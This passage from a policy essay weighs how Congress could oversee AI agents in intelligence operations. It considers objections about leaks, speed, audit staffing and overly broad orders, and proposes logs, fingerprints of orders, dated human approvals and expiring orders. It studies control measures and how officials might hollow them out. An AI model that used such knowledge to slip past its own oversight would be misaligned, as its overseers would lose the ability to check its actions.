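A new majority's interest also may not last. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article from mid-2026, complained that the outgoing Congress was neglecting the intelligence agencies and had let Section 702 expire on June 14. Lawmakers investigate most eagerly when the other party holds the White House. The new majority therefore has good reason to write record-keeping duties into law as well as hold hearings, because those duties would still apply under a president of its own party.

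### Leaks, speed, cost and broad orders

Security officials can reasonably object that every additional copy of an order increases the risk of a leak. A target list is among the most sensitive parts of an operation, and the notice Malik and colleagues propose would have to describe it. A committee could reduce the risk by holding only a fingerprint of the order while the order itself stayed in a safe. An inspector general who is already cleared could keep a sealed copy, and the committee would then need to see the order only if a dispute arose.

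Speed is a serious concern when an agent is pursuing a hacker who may disappear within minutes. Recording an action takes no noticeable time, and software can check a list of networks almost instantly, so only a request to enter an unlisted network would have to wait for a person. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and entering a telephone company's network surely qualifies. If there is no time for the usual paperwork, the person could give an emergency approval and record it as one, with the reasons to follow within 48 hours.

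Some delay would remain, and the government could occasionally lose a target because of it. Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, which it considers a serious drawback given foreign competition. It therefore favors rules that add real protection without greatly reducing what the government can do. Automatic logs and fingerprints fit that description much better than requiring a committee to approve each action.

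Most of the cost is for staff rather than data storage. If each check in a random audit took four hours, 300 checks would take one person about 30 working weeks. If only one label in a thousand were false, an auditor would need nearly 3,000 checks, or almost six years of work, to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. AI systems could do the first review and leave doubtful cases to people, who should also recheck some of the cases the AI cleared. Forethought also proposes expanding the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. This would be expensive, but so is reconstructing missing records later, as the Senate committee had to do when it built its own list of the CIA's prisoners.

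The hardest objection to answer is that stricter rules will lead to broader orders. If officials know that someone will compare each action with the order, they can ask the general to approve "any other network" from the start. All the records would then be accurate but of little use. Congress could require orders to name the networks an agent may enter and to expire after a fixed time. It could also require early notice of the target, so that a committee could object to a vague description before the agent acts.

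Some missions, such as a search for hackers whose location nobody knows, cannot start with a list of networks. An order for such a mission could let the agent examine many networks from the outside but require a new, dated approval before it entered each one. Officials might approve every request without reading it, but the log would at least show how many they had approved and how long each decision took.
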